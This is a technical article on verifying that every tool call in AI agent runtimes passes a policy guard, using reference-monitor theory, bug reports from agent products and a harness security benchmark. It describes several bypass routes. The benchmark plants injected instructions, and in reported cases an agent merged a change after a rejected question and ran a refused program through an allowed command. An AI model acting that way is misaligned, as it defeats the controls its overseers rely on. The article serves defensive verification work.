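# Verifying that every tool call in an AI agent framework passes the policy guard

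## What has to be shown: a guard on every path to every tool

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that can act in the world. The model itself only produces text. To read a file, run a shell command or send an email, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The program, called the agent runtime (or the harness, in a coding agent), carries out the call. Models make mistakes, and text planted in a web page or document can steer them, so developers add a policy guard, which is code that allows or denies a tool call before it runs. The guard gives no protection on a path that bypasses it, so verification has to show that no such path exists. Operating-system designers faced this problem in the early 1970s, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

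### The loop of an agent runtime

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls` and report the output. The runtime executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user instead of another call. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

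Codex supplies a shell tool, the interface to the model supplies web search, and users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that agent runtimes use to find and call outside tools. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, so the developer cannot always list every tool in advance.

The guard belongs between the request and the execution. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the toolkit built on its coding agent Claude Code, puts it at the step where the runtime executes tools. There, a hook, a fixed place where a program calls a separately written check, can intercept, modify or block the call. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Ordinarily, then, the model emits a tool call,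 a dispatcher in the runtime receives it, the guard decides whether to allow it, and an executor runs the tool if the guard allows it.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard's work as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Let *s* be the current state of everything the policy depends on, and *t* the proposed tool call. The guard suspends execution and computes the state that the call would produce, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). It then applies a policy Π to *s′*, which returns either Allow or Block. On Allow, the runtime runs the tool and *s′* becomes the current state. On Block, the runtime discards *s′* and tells the model why. These equations assume that the guard has already received the call, and whether every call reaches it depends on the rest of the runtime.

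### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who writes programs to reach other people's data. To counter this, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do.

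The study sets three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must always invoke it. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases or that the system always invokes it.

The requirement of constant invocation means, Anderson reasons, that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The study's example is GCOS III, an operating system for the HIS 635 computer. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program had to call the supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory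 check switched off, even while it worked on the user's behalf. The supervisor was too large to qualify as the reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely. Similarly, if an agent runtime has an internal routine that runs tools without calling the guard, the developer must also verify that routine and everything that can influence it.

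*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also calls for scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should then find out whether the trouble is real.

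They also explained that violations survive because normal users do not try to take unwanted paths, so the flaws that open those paths do not show up in normal use. They therefore wanted protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line.

The 1972 criteria need little adjustment for agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to current defences and finds that rules written into a model's prompt meet none of the three. The model may not follow the rule, hostile text in the same prompt can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. A check in code outside the model can do better, but it is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers".

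### The property, stated on a graph

"Every path" here means every path through a graph of the runtime. Each node is a step or a function, and an arrow runs from one node to another if control can pass that way. Some nodes are entry points, where outside input can start execution, such as a system call in a kernel, a web request in a server, or a model turn in an agent runtime. Others are sensitive operations, such as writing a file or sending a message, which must never run unchecked. An unguarded path leads from an entry point to a sensitive operation without passing through the guard.

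The guard dominates an operation if every path from an entry point to that operation passes through the guard. The idea comes from the study of control-flow graphs. Cooper, Harvey and Kennedy note in *A Simple, Fast Dominance Algorithm* that the problem of finding dominators has a long history. The usual definition assumes a single start node, so if a runtime has several entry points, the analyst adds an artificial start node with an arrow to each of them.

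The guard's "allow" outcome must dominate the operation. It isn't enough for the call to the guard to dominate it, because a runtime could call the guard on every path, log a denial and run the tool anyway.

Even with that refinement, dominance is too weak by itself. Anthropic notes that a model can request several tool calls in one response. Suppose it requests three, and the runtime passes only the first to the guard before it executes all of them. Every path to the executor now goes through the guard, so dominance holds, and two calls have run unexamined. The property therefore needs a condition on data as well as on control:

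> For each sensitive operation, the guard dominates it, and the guard examined the same object and arguments that the operation then uses.

A program can break the condition on data more subtly by checking one object and using another, which is called a check-then-use gap. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, found one in Linux's handling of the `fcntl` system call. The kernel checked a pointer to an open file, but a later function looked the file up again by its number. A user's process could change which file the number referred to between those two steps, causing the kernel to approve one file and operate on another. An agent runtime has the same weakness if another process can redirect a path after the guard approves a write to it and before the write happens, or if a later hook can rewrite the arguments.

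The gap also makes it harder to decide where to put the guard. Jaeger and colleagues describe the choice for an operating system. All requests from user programs enter the kernel through the system-call interface, so it is easy to show that a check placed there covers every request, but the kernel may not use the object that the check examined. A check placed deep in the kernel, next to the operation, examines the object that is actually used. But any kernel function can touch sensitive data, so it is no longer obvious that a check precedes every such access. A developer who chooses between one guard at the dispatcher and separate guards inside the tools faces much the same trade-off.

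### A resumed run

Dominance can fail even in a small runtime with a dispatcher, a guard and an executor. In this example, the runtime can save its state to disk during a long task, including any tool call still waiting to run, and resume the task later. Because a waiting call had already been through the dispatcher, the programmer had the resume routine send it straight to the executor, bypassing the guard.

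| Entry point | Path to the executor | Passes the guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Model turn | model turn → dispatcher → guard → executor | Yes |
| Resume | resume routine → executor | No |

A rule given in WPI's *Defining a Loop*, notes on control-flow graphs from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, settles the matter without listing paths at all. A node can dominate the executor only if it is the executor or if it dominates every node with an arrow into the executor. Here those nodes are the guard and the resume routine. The guard dominates itself, but it does not dominate the resume routine, which execution can reach directly from the start. Written as sets of dominators:

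- Dom(guard) = {start, model turn, dispatcher, guard}
- Dom(resume routine) = {start, resume routine}
- Dom(executor) = {executor} together with whatever the two sets above share, which gives {start, executor}

The last set does not contain the guard. Deleting the guard from the graph and searching for a remaining path to the executor gives the same answer.

The guard's approval of this call before the save is not enough, because the policy may have changed overnight. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered result. More seriously, the saved state is a file, and anyone who can edit it can add a call that the guard never checked. The resume routine therefore takes outside input and counts as an entry point in its own right.

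Resumption is an ordinary feature of shipped runtimes. Anthropic lets a hook return "defer", which ends the turn so that the application can resume the tool call later. Li and colleagues edited saved sessions of three coding agents and found that all three loaded a forged record on resume without an integrity check. The record arrived as a user message, which the model would still have had to act on, so neither case shows a resumed call skipping a guard. Both do show that resumption is a real entry point and belongs on an analyst's list.

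The fix is to send resumed calls to the dispatcher. The only arrow into the executor then comes from the guard, and Dom(executor) becomes {start, dispatcher, guard, executor}. The guard must also check the call as loaded from the file, and the executor must run that same call.

### Always called, the right check, the right decision

People who say that a guard "covers" an operation may mean that the runtime always calls the guard before the operation runs, that the guard applies the right check to it, or that the guard decides correctly. They often present evidence for one of these claims as if it proved the others.

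Jaeger and colleagues treat the first two separately, asking whether the hooks in Linux stand in front of every controlled operation and then which authorization each operation requires. A kernel path that checks for permission to read a file and then writes to it has a hook in the right place that makes the wrong check. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, makes the same distinction by requiring the reference monitor to establish both that the user may refer to the object and that the reference is of the right kind, such as read or write. In an agent runtime, a developer could cause a wrong check by registering a "send email" tool under the policy for reading email. The guard would run on every call to the tool, but it would check for permission to read email instead of permission to send it.

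A guard that checks every call can still make wrong decisions, a separate problem addressed in work by Solko-Breslin and colleagues. Their guard relies on classifiers that are sometimes wrong. In one example, a policy forbids passing on messages that refer to a certain company, and a classifier estimates the probability that each of two messages does so at 0.45 and 0.25. A guard that checks each message separately against a cut-off of 0.50 allows the call. But the probability that at least one message refers to the company could be as high as 0.70, depending on how the two are correlated. The paper's method computes an upper bound on the combined risk, whatever the correlations, and blocks the call if the bound exceeds a set threshold. Any call it allows has a true risk no higher than the threshold, provided the input probabilities are right.

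That proof concerns the monitor's decisions, and its threat model assumes that the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor. This assumption is false in the runtime with the faulty resume routine, so the theorem, though still correct, does not apply to the resumed call.

### What an analysis can miss

Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens. Either can miss a real unguarded path (a false negative) or report a path that is not a real problem (a false positive).

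Static analysis can cover all the paths in the code, but, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, these include paths that no execution could take, and the tool may report them. Dynamic analysis covers only the paths that the test runs exercise, so it can miss faulty ones. In the resumed-run example, a log of a thousand normal turns would show the guard running before the executor every time. The log will not contain the faulty path unless some test saves a task with a call still waiting and then restores it.

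Static analysis would probably find it, because the path is in the resume routine's code, but only if the call graph, the map of which functions can call which others, includes the call from that routine to the executor. Runtimes often keep their tools in a registry and look them up by name while the program runs, so the call is indirect and its target is not named in the source code. An analyzer that ignores indirect calls will miss this one and report nothing.

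An analysis is sound if, under stated assumptions, it has no false negatives. Reading the source code is not enough to make a tool sound. Jaeger and colleagues had to add several checks to their type-based analysis to make it sound, including one that verifies that the code does not reassign a variable. Sound tools also usually produce false positives. When a sound tool cannot determine the target of an indirect call, it has to consider every target that its assumptions allow, including some that will never occur.

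An engineer has to spend time reading and dismissing each false positive. The same paper calls reducing false positives a key remaining issue, and someone who has dismissed fifty false alarms may well dismiss the fifty-first too quickly. But an engineer can at least examine a false alarm, while a false negative leaves an open path and no sign of it. A tool that finds seven gaps out of ten is still useful for hunting bugs, but even one missed gap defeats the purpose of showing that there are none. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement" and thought it hard to prove for this reason.

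The Air Force used "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into a system to test it. In 1972, Anderson observed that when such a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown, although no team was known to have failed at that point. A developer learns little more from an unsound tool that reports nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that a runtime has one unguarded path, and that the tool would find such a path 70% of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the path exists is still about 23%. The developer can calculate this only if the tool's detection rate is known, and for most tools nobody has measured it.

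A clean report from a sound tool is much stronger evidence, but only as far as the tool's assumptions hold. If such a tool analyzes the small runtime above with the model turn as the only entry point, it will examine every path from there and correctly report that none is unguarded.

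## What the guards in shipped agent products cover

Shipped agent products rarely have one guard in front of every tool. Coverage depends on the kind of tool, which agent makes the call, where the call runs and whether the guard's code works, and it changes between releases. Three products with public documentation or bug reports show most of this variation: OpenAI's Agents SDK (a library for building agents), Claude Code, and Cursor (a code editor with an agent that is also available as a command-line program).

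### Where each product puts its guard

The Agents SDK has three kinds of checks, called guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, as of late November 2026, describes where each kind runs. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. A tool guardrail runs only on the function tools the developer has attached it to, which are pieces of the developer's own code that the model can call. Only tool guardrails therefore check individual tool calls. They can let a call continue, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the run with an error.

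An input guardrail is a poor substitute, even for the first agent. By default it runs in parallel with the model, and OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the manual for the JavaScript version, warns that the model may run tools before the guardrail rejects the input. The guardrail's "allow" outcome therefore does not dominate any tool call. A developer can make the model wait for the result, but the guardrail still checks the user's message rather than the arguments of a later call.

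During 2026, OpenAI revised its list of what the tool guardrails do not cover. In March the manual listed hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, and the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. By May, the Japanese edition, *ガードレール*, also listed handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, and agents that a developer turns into tools with `agent.asTool()`. The March edition may have left handoffs out, so the longer list does not show that coverage shrank. According to a September summary of the guide by the security vendor Arcjet, tools from local MCP servers could by then carry guardrails, but hosted MCP tools still could not.

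| Kind of call in the Agents SDK | Does a tool guardrail run? |
|---|---|
| Function tool defined with `tool()` | Yes, if the developer attached one |
| Tool from a local MCP server | Yes, if the developer configured one |
| Hosted tool, including hosted MCP tools | No |
| Built-in computer, shell and patch tools | No |
| Handoff to another agent | No |
| Agent used as a tool through `agent.asTool()` | No direct option to attach one |

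A call in one of the "No" rows may still be checked by the SDK's separate approval mechanism. This pauses the run before a tool executes and returns a saved state, which the application can resume after a person or policy approves or rejects the call. OpenAI recommends it for shell commands, edits and sensitive MCP actions, and notes that the pause also works after a handoff or inside a nested agent. A developer who uses guardrails for some tools and approvals for others has to verify the coverage of both.

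Claude Code places its check at the dispatcher. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference* (version of 22 November 2026), an event named `PreToolUse` fires before every tool call in the agent's loop, whether the tool is built in or comes from an MCP server, with one stated exception, a tool named `EndConversation`. This coverage is broader than that of OpenAI's tool guardrails, but the event does not always lead to a hook running. The runtime first compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a pattern that selects which tools the hook applies to, and then tests the call's arguments if the hook sets a condition on them. If both match, the runtime starts the hook's code, waits for an answer and acts on it. Otherwise, it skips the hook and the call continues to the product's ordinary permission rules. Anthropic describes the condition on arguments as "best-effort" and advises developers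 to use those permission rules, instead of a hook, for a hard allow or deny.

Cursor has similar hooks. According to its documentation, as quoted by users on the company's forum, the `preToolUse` hook "fires for all tools". That is a claim of complete mediation for the tool interface, so a single counterexample would refute it.

The known gaps in these products have five main causes: a second dispatch route, a tool not named in the guard's rules, delegation to a subagent, execution on the provider's servers, and a hook that fails or times out.

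### A second dispatch route

The Agents SDK presents a handoff to the model much like a function tool, and the model requests it in much the same way. But OpenAI explains that the SDK runs handoffs through a separate path, so they bypass the tool guardrails, which are part of the function-tool pipeline. The model's requests alone therefore don't show which ones passed a guardrail.

In Cursor, hooks did not fire for `AskQuestion`, the tool the agent uses to ask the user a question. *Cursor CLI AskQuestion tool skips preToolUse and postToolUse hooks* describes a test in which a user attached a logging script to 18 hook events, then had the agent run a shell command, ask a question and run a second shell command. The log showed the full sequence of events for both shell commands but no entry for the question. The shell commands served as controls, showing that the script and configuration worked.

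Cursor confirmed the bug and said the tool was not connected to the hooks in either the editor or the command-line program. The first report concerned command-line build 2026.05.28. Another user found the same behaviour in version 3.9.16 in July 2026, and Cursor had posted no fix by 24 November. According to the July report, Claude Code had a similar gap for its own question tool and closed it in version 2.1.85.

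Asking a question changes no file and sends no message, so a developer might leave it off the list of sensitive operations, but the agent can treat the answer as permission for another action. A third user in the thread described a scripted session in which the agent asked whether to merge a code change and the program automatically rejected the question. The agent treated the rejection as a yes and merged the change. The merge was presumably a separate tool call, and a guard on that call would protect against this more directly.

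According to a reply in *Unstable Cursor Hooks*, from around version 3.7.19 in June 2026, `preToolUse` does not fire for Cursor's built-in web search or for `AskQuestion`. The reply mentions no fix. The user in that thread had tested the hooks by asking the model which ones worked, and the reply warned that a model cannot report this reliably. An external log with control calls, as in the `AskQuestion` report, is much better evidence.

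### Tools that the guard's rules do not name

A guard that selects tools by name can miss tools its author did not think of. In Claude Code, a hook with the matcher `Bash` applies to the main tool for shell commands. The model can also start shell commands through a second tool, Monitor, but a `PreToolUse` hook with a `Bash` matcher runs for those commands only since version 2.1.314. According to Anthropic, the hook can deny a Monitor command or have the runtime ask the user about it, but it cannot approve or rewrite the command. The hook does not run when Monitor watches a network connection instead of running a command, and a `Bash` matcher on a hook that runs after tool calls does not cover Monitor. A hook with no matcher receives Monitor calls without relying on this special rule.

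The PowerShell tool also has its own name, so a hook for shell commands on Windows has to list both. MCP tool names follow the pattern `mcp__server__tool`. The matcher `mcp__memory__.*` covers every tool on a server named "memory". The shorter `mcp__memory` matches none of them, because the runtime treats a matcher made only of ordinary name characters as an exact string, and no tool has exactly that name. If the server comes bundled with a plugin, the plugin's name becomes part of the tool's name, so a matcher for the plain server name never fires.

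The same problem arises when different tools can produce the same effect. Anthropic notes that a hook on the Write and Edit tools does not run when a shell command writes the file, and refers developers to the sandbox for that case, since it restricts the process from outside. Li and colleagues audited three command-line agents and found that access checks are in individual tools and do not cover the process as a whole. Under the earlier definition, the sensitive operation is writing a file, whichever tool does it, so showing that a guard dominates the Write tool does not show that it dominates the operation.

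One remedy is to register the hook without a matcher, so that it runs on every call, and have its code deny any tool name it does not recognise. Anthropic instead recommends targeting specific tools whenever possible. That is reasonable for a hook that formats code or sends notifications, but it makes a policy guard's coverage depend on a list that someone must update whenever the product gains a tool.

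### Delegation to a subagent

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. It makes its own tool calls, which a guard attached only to the main agent would miss. In Claude Code, hooks from settings files, an administrator's managed policy and plugins also run inside subagents, and the hook's input identifies which agent made the call. Hooks can also be defined in a subagent's own file, but these run only while that subagent is running. If the file belongs to a project, the user must also have accepted a trust dialog for its folder. Starting a non-interactive session does not count as accepting it, so a guard that worked in interactive tests may not run in an automated session.

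In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a tool guardrail is attached to the tool, so it runs no matter which agent makes the call, while an input guardrail runs only for the first agent. For workflows where a manager agent delegates to others, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Cursor has had a bug in which the runtime calls the guard but ignores its answer. *`subagentStart` Hook Deny Is Not Enforced* describes a hook that a user of version 3.12.17 wrote to stop subagents from using certain models. The hook ran and returned a denial, which Cursor displayed, but the subagent kept running in the background. Cursor reproduced the problem and filed a bug, but had posted no fix by August 2026. In the meantime, it suggested making the decision in the `preToolUse` hook, which also receives the name of the requested model.

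The condition on data can fail at the same point. According to *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*, a hook can return a rewritten prompt for a new subagent, but Cursor starts the subagent with the original prompt. This is a user's report, and Cursor does not appear to have replied to it, so it carries less weight than the confirmed bug. If the report is accurate, the runtime executes a different request from the one the hook approved.

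A log of hook calls would show complete coverage in both cases. To find either fault, a tester has to check what the subagent did after the hook returned its decision.

### Execution on the provider's servers

A hosted tool runs on the provider's servers, and the developer's process may receive nothing until the result comes back. A check in that process can stop the action only if the provider pauses to request approval, as OpenAI does for some calls. Analyzing the developer's code cannot establish a stronger guarantee, because the code that performs the action is on the provider's servers.

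Hooks can also fail when the whole agent runs in the cloud. In *Project-level hooks and root-level hooks no longer work in Cloud Agents*, users reported that their hooks did not run in Cursor's cloud agents. Cursor confirmed the bug, could give no date for a fix and suggested running the agent locally. A later thread, *Cursor Cloud agents do not run 'afterAgentResponse' or 'stop' hooks*, describes a narrower problem in version 3.2.21 from May 2026. Cursor reproduced it and found that the hooks for session start, prompt submission and the end of a response did not run in the cloud, but the tool-call hooks did. Cursor may have restored the tool-call hooks between the two reports, but neither thread mentions a fix, and both bugs were open at the last reply.

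Claude Code fires the same events in the cloud as on the user's machine, but a cloud session does not read the settings file in the user's home directory, so a hook defined only in that file does not run there. This leaves the same gap in coverage as a bug would, but bug reports would not mention it because Anthropic documents it as a rule about where settings apply.

### Hooks that fail or time out

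A hook is a program, so it can crash, hang or fail to start, and the runtime must then either allow or block the tool call. For most hooks, Claude Code allows it by default. A shell-command hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. Exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not block the call unless the hook also printed a valid decision. Anthropic warns that if the path to a hook is mistyped, the hook never runs and calls proceed, while the user sees only an error notice in the transcript.

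Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to "block". The software kit for building on Claude Code gained the same option in version 0.3.317 for TypeScript and 0.2.177 for Python. In the kit, a hook can be a callback function inside the developer's own application. The kit's defaults differ, though, because Anthropic treats a callback that times out more strictly than one that crashes.

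| Type of `PreToolUse` hook | If it fails | If it times out |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command or web request, default | Call continues | Call continues |
| Shell command or web request, `onFailure: "block"` | Call blocked | Call blocked |
| Callback function, default | Call continues | Call blocked |
| Callback function, `onFailure: "block"` | Call blocked | Call blocked |
| Hook that calls an MCP tool | Call continues | Call continues |

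"Continues" means that the call goes on to the ordinary permission rules, which may still stop it. The exception is a Windows machine without Git Bash, where a failed shell-command hook can block the call even though nobody set the option. Installing Git Bash removes this protection, so the developer cannot assume that a test result from one machine applies to another without checking the setup.

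Some failures happen before or after the hook runs. Version 2.1.304 introduced a limit on the hooks that skills (reusable packages of instructions) can register in a session, and a skill that exceeds it runs without any of its hooks. If a hook hands its decision to a background process and exits, a denial may come too late for the runtime to read. Anthropic fixed a related fault in version 2.1.208. Before then, a tool call could still proceed if the user interrupted the session while a callback was deciding.

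Continuing after a guard failure keeps one broken script from halting all work, but it also lets a call reach the executor without an "allow" from the guard, so the guard no longer dominates the executor. A guard that must hold on every path therefore has to block the call when it fails. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

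Blocking on failure helps only if the runtime tries to call the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user reported that Cursor's command-line build 2026.08.11 ran none of the hooks from the user's settings on Windows. Several had `failClosed`, Cursor's equivalent option, switched on, but the file reads and shell commands they should have blocked still ran. The hook script returned the correct denial when the user ran it by hand. Cursor does not appear to have replied, so this case is unconfirmed.

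### A survey of forty harnesses

These cases come from three products, and mostly from what their makers chose to document or their users happened to notice. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) more systematically surveyed 40 coding harnesses, 27 of which they classed as open-source and 13 as closed-source. They used documentation, and source code where they could get it, to define ten kinds of security mechanism, such as lists of permitted commands, limits on file paths, permissions for MCP tools and audit logging. Two researchers and three language models then independently rated all 400 combinations of harness and mechanism. Each final rating required agreement from at least three of the five raters, and people settled the 18 cases without a majority.

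The mechanism was confirmed present in 205 of the 400 cases and confirmed absent in 83. The other 112 remained unknown. More than half of the confirmed mechanisms, 109, did nothing until the user switched them on. The evidence was insufficient or conflicting in 53% of cases for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. An outside assessor often cannot establish that a guard exists, let alone that it covers every path.

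In the second part of the study, Zhu and colleagues tested nine of the ten mechanisms, leaving out audit logging because it only records events. They used six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Every harness ran the same model, GLM-5.2. They wrote 23 coding tasks and planted misleading material in the project files, tool descriptions and web services that the agent would encounter. They ran each task ten times with the mechanism on and ten times with it off, where the product allowed both settings, for a total of 2,500 trials. They used fixed checks on files, databases and recorded events to measure how much of the real task the agent had completed and how many of the planted actions had taken effect.

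| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | +18.3 |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | −24.5 |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | −1.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | +5.2 |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | +0.5 |
| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | −1.9 |
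| File-path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | +0.3 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | −34.0 |
| Project trust setting | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | −20.0 |

Unlike the other settings, automatic approval removes a check when switched on. When it was off, a separate model reviewed each permission request. The entire loss of task success under the project trust setting came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted.

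The averages hide large differences between products. Restricting file paths cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but in Claude Code attack success stayed at 97.5%. The presence of this feature therefore doesn't show how much protection it gives. When attacks succeed with a mechanism switched on, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to other tools or commands that still reach the protected operation. In one such run they traced in Qwen Code, the harness refused a program that was not on the list of allowed commands, and the agent then ran it through an allowed command.

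These percentages do not measure complete mediation. An attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted instructions and nothing stops the resulting action, so a low figure can reflect a cautious model as well as a good guard. Read-only mode had little to prevent, because only 8.3% of attack checks succeeded without it. Even a result of zero successes in 40 checks covers only the few routes that the tasks happened to offer. The failures are more informative, because each one demonstrates a path on which the harness did not prevent the action. The choice of harnesses also probably makes the field look better than it is, because the six were open-source products with at most one mechanism rated absent or unknown.

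Zhu and colleagues advise makers to publish a description of each mechanism for a specific product version. It should state whether the mechanism exists, whether it is on by default, how users can change that, and which inputs or operations it covers. They also want the product to display the settings actually in force. Anthropic's entry on Monitor commands comes close to this format, since it names the version, the tool and the decisions the hook can make. Zhu and colleagues also recommend testing other paths to each protected operation, and repeating the tests whenever the maker changes how the runtime routes tool calls.

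## Linux Security Modules, 2002: type checking and run-time tracing of the same hooks

In 2001 and 2002, IBM researchers Antony Edwards, Trent Jaeger and Xiaolan Zhang tried to determine whether a new set of security hooks in Linux ran before every sensitive operation. They built one tool that analyses the kernel's source code and another that records what the kernel does while it runs. Both tools found real gaps, mostly different ones.

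### Hooks inside the kernel

Traditional Unix permissions distinguish only a file's owner, its group and everyone else, and any program running as root can change them. By 2001 several projects had written stricter controls for Linux, each with its own changes to the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, wanted one set of generic hooks instead, so that an administrator could load whichever security module suited the system. Several of the projects then built Linux Security Modules (LSM) together. In Linux 2.4.16, Jaeger and colleagues counted 216 hooks, which could call 153 different functions in a module.

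The system call `lseek`, which moves the current position in an open file, shows how a hook works. A program gives the kernel a file number, and the kernel looks up the file and passes it to the hook, which calls the loaded module. If the module denies the request, the kernel returns an error. Otherwise it moves the position.

Hooks inside the kernel are harder to verify than checks at the system call boundary. Opening a file for writing is one request that needs one check at the boundary, but inside the kernel it becomes a series of steps, with separate checks for searching a directory, following a link and writing to the file. The policy is defined in terms of actions such as "write this file", while the code reads and writes fields in data structures. So before looking for missing hooks, an analyst has to work out which accesses are sensitive and which permission each needs.

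The people who placed the hooks had no such analysis. According to UC Riverside's lecture slides *Linux Security Modules* (2025), Cowan, one of the lead developers, answered "We don't" when asked how anyone knew that LSM provided complete mediation.

### Complete mediation and complete authorization

*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) distinguishes complete mediation from complete authorization. Any hook on the object is enough for complete mediation, but complete authorization requires every check that the particular operation needs.

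Deleting a file shows the difference between complete mediation and complete authorization. Before the kernel removes an entry from a directory, the hooks must check that the process may search the directory, write to it and remove that file from it. A kernel that made only the first check would still satisfy complete mediation, because a hook had run on the directory. But it would fail complete authorization, and a process could delete files without permission.

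To test either property with a program, the researchers defined a sensitive operation as any read or write of a field in one of twelve types of data structure. These include files, sockets, tasks (the kernel's records of running processes) and inodes (its records of files on disk). System calls are supposed to reach the rest of the kernel's data through these structures, but Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) acknowledge in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that they have not explicitly validated this assumption. If some kernel code reaches protected data by another route, neither tool will report that access.

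### Types for checked and unchecked objects

The static tool is built on CQUAL, a program that finds bugs in C code by extending the language's types. C already has qualifiers such as `const`, which marks a value that the code may not change. CQUAL lets users define more qualifiers and reports any place where the code breaks their rules. Zhang and colleagues used two, `$checked` and `$unchecked`, to record whether a hook had approved an object. These were enough because they did not need to know the object's value, though they had at first thought they would need a much more powerful analyser that follows data through the whole kernel.

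The rule connecting the two is a subtype relation, `$checked < $unchecked`. Code may use a checked object wherever it could use an unchecked one, but not the other way round. This simplified example shows the rule at work:

```c
int use_file(struct file * $checked f);      /* reads a field of f */

int example_call(unsigned int fd)
{
    struct file * $unchecked f = fget(fd);   /* look up the file */

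    if (security_hook(f) != 0)               /* ask the module */
        return -1;

    struct file * $checked Cf = (struct file * $checked) f;
    return use_file(Cf);                     /* accepted */
}
```

The function `use_file` accepts only a checked file, because it reads one of the file's fields. The variable `f` starts as unchecked. After the hook approves the file, a new variable `Cf` refers to the same file with the checked qualifier, so passing `Cf` to `use_file` is legal. If the last line passed `f` instead, CQUAL would report a type error.

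For each variable that refers to a protected object, the verification has seven steps:

1. Find the function that first sets the variable.
2. Find the sensitive operations on the object and the functions that contain them.
3. Find the function that calls a hook on the object.
4. Verify that every sensitive operation inside that function comes after the hook.
5. Verify that the code does not assign a different object to the variable after the hook.
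6. Trace the chains of calls from the function that sets the variable to the functions that contain sensitive operations.
7. Verify that every one of these chains includes a hook.

If the code does assign a new object in step 5, the analysis starts again from that assignment.

The kernel has too many of these variables to label by hand, so the team modified the GCC compiler to print the location of each relevant declaration and field access, and wrote scripts that insert the qualifiers into the source. Local variables of a protected type start as unchecked. If a function reads or writes a field of one of its parameters, the scripts mark that parameter as checked. CQUAL carries out steps 6 and 7 by inferring the qualifiers of the remaining parameters from the calls between functions.

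The hook itself was harder to handle, because the version of CQUAL they used gives a variable one qualifier for its whole scope and so cannot represent a variable that becomes checked halfway through a function. A script works around this by declaring a new variable after the hook, like `Cf` above, and replacing the old name on every later line. Because execution does not always follow the order of the lines, the modified compiler verifies two conditions on the function's control-flow graph: no jump leads from below the hook back to above it, and no path from above the hook to below it skips the hook. The second condition is dominance within a single function. Most hooks met both conditions, and the researchers handled the exceptions by hand.

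A developer could use the same idea in an agent runtime written in a language with strict types. The executor would accept only values of a type such as `CheckedCall`, which only the guard could create. A resume routine that loaded a waiting call from disk and sent it straight to the executor would fail to compile. Casting an ordinary call to the checked type would bypass this protection, so a reviewer would still have to search for such casts.

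### The errors on Linux 2.4.9

Zhang and colleagues analysed four subsystems of Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM patch of September 2001, counting both source errors and path errors. A source error is a variable that the code uses unchecked in at least one place that requires a checked object. A path error is a distinct chain of calls that leads to such a use, so one variable can account for several path errors. The arrows in the table show the counts before and after the researchers removed functions they called "safe".

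| Subsystem | Path errors | Source errors | Variables with an error, before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 → 37 | 57 → 31 | 10% |
| Memory management | 18 → 14 | 17 → 13 | 9% |
| Networking | 431 → 73 | 308 → 55 | 22% |
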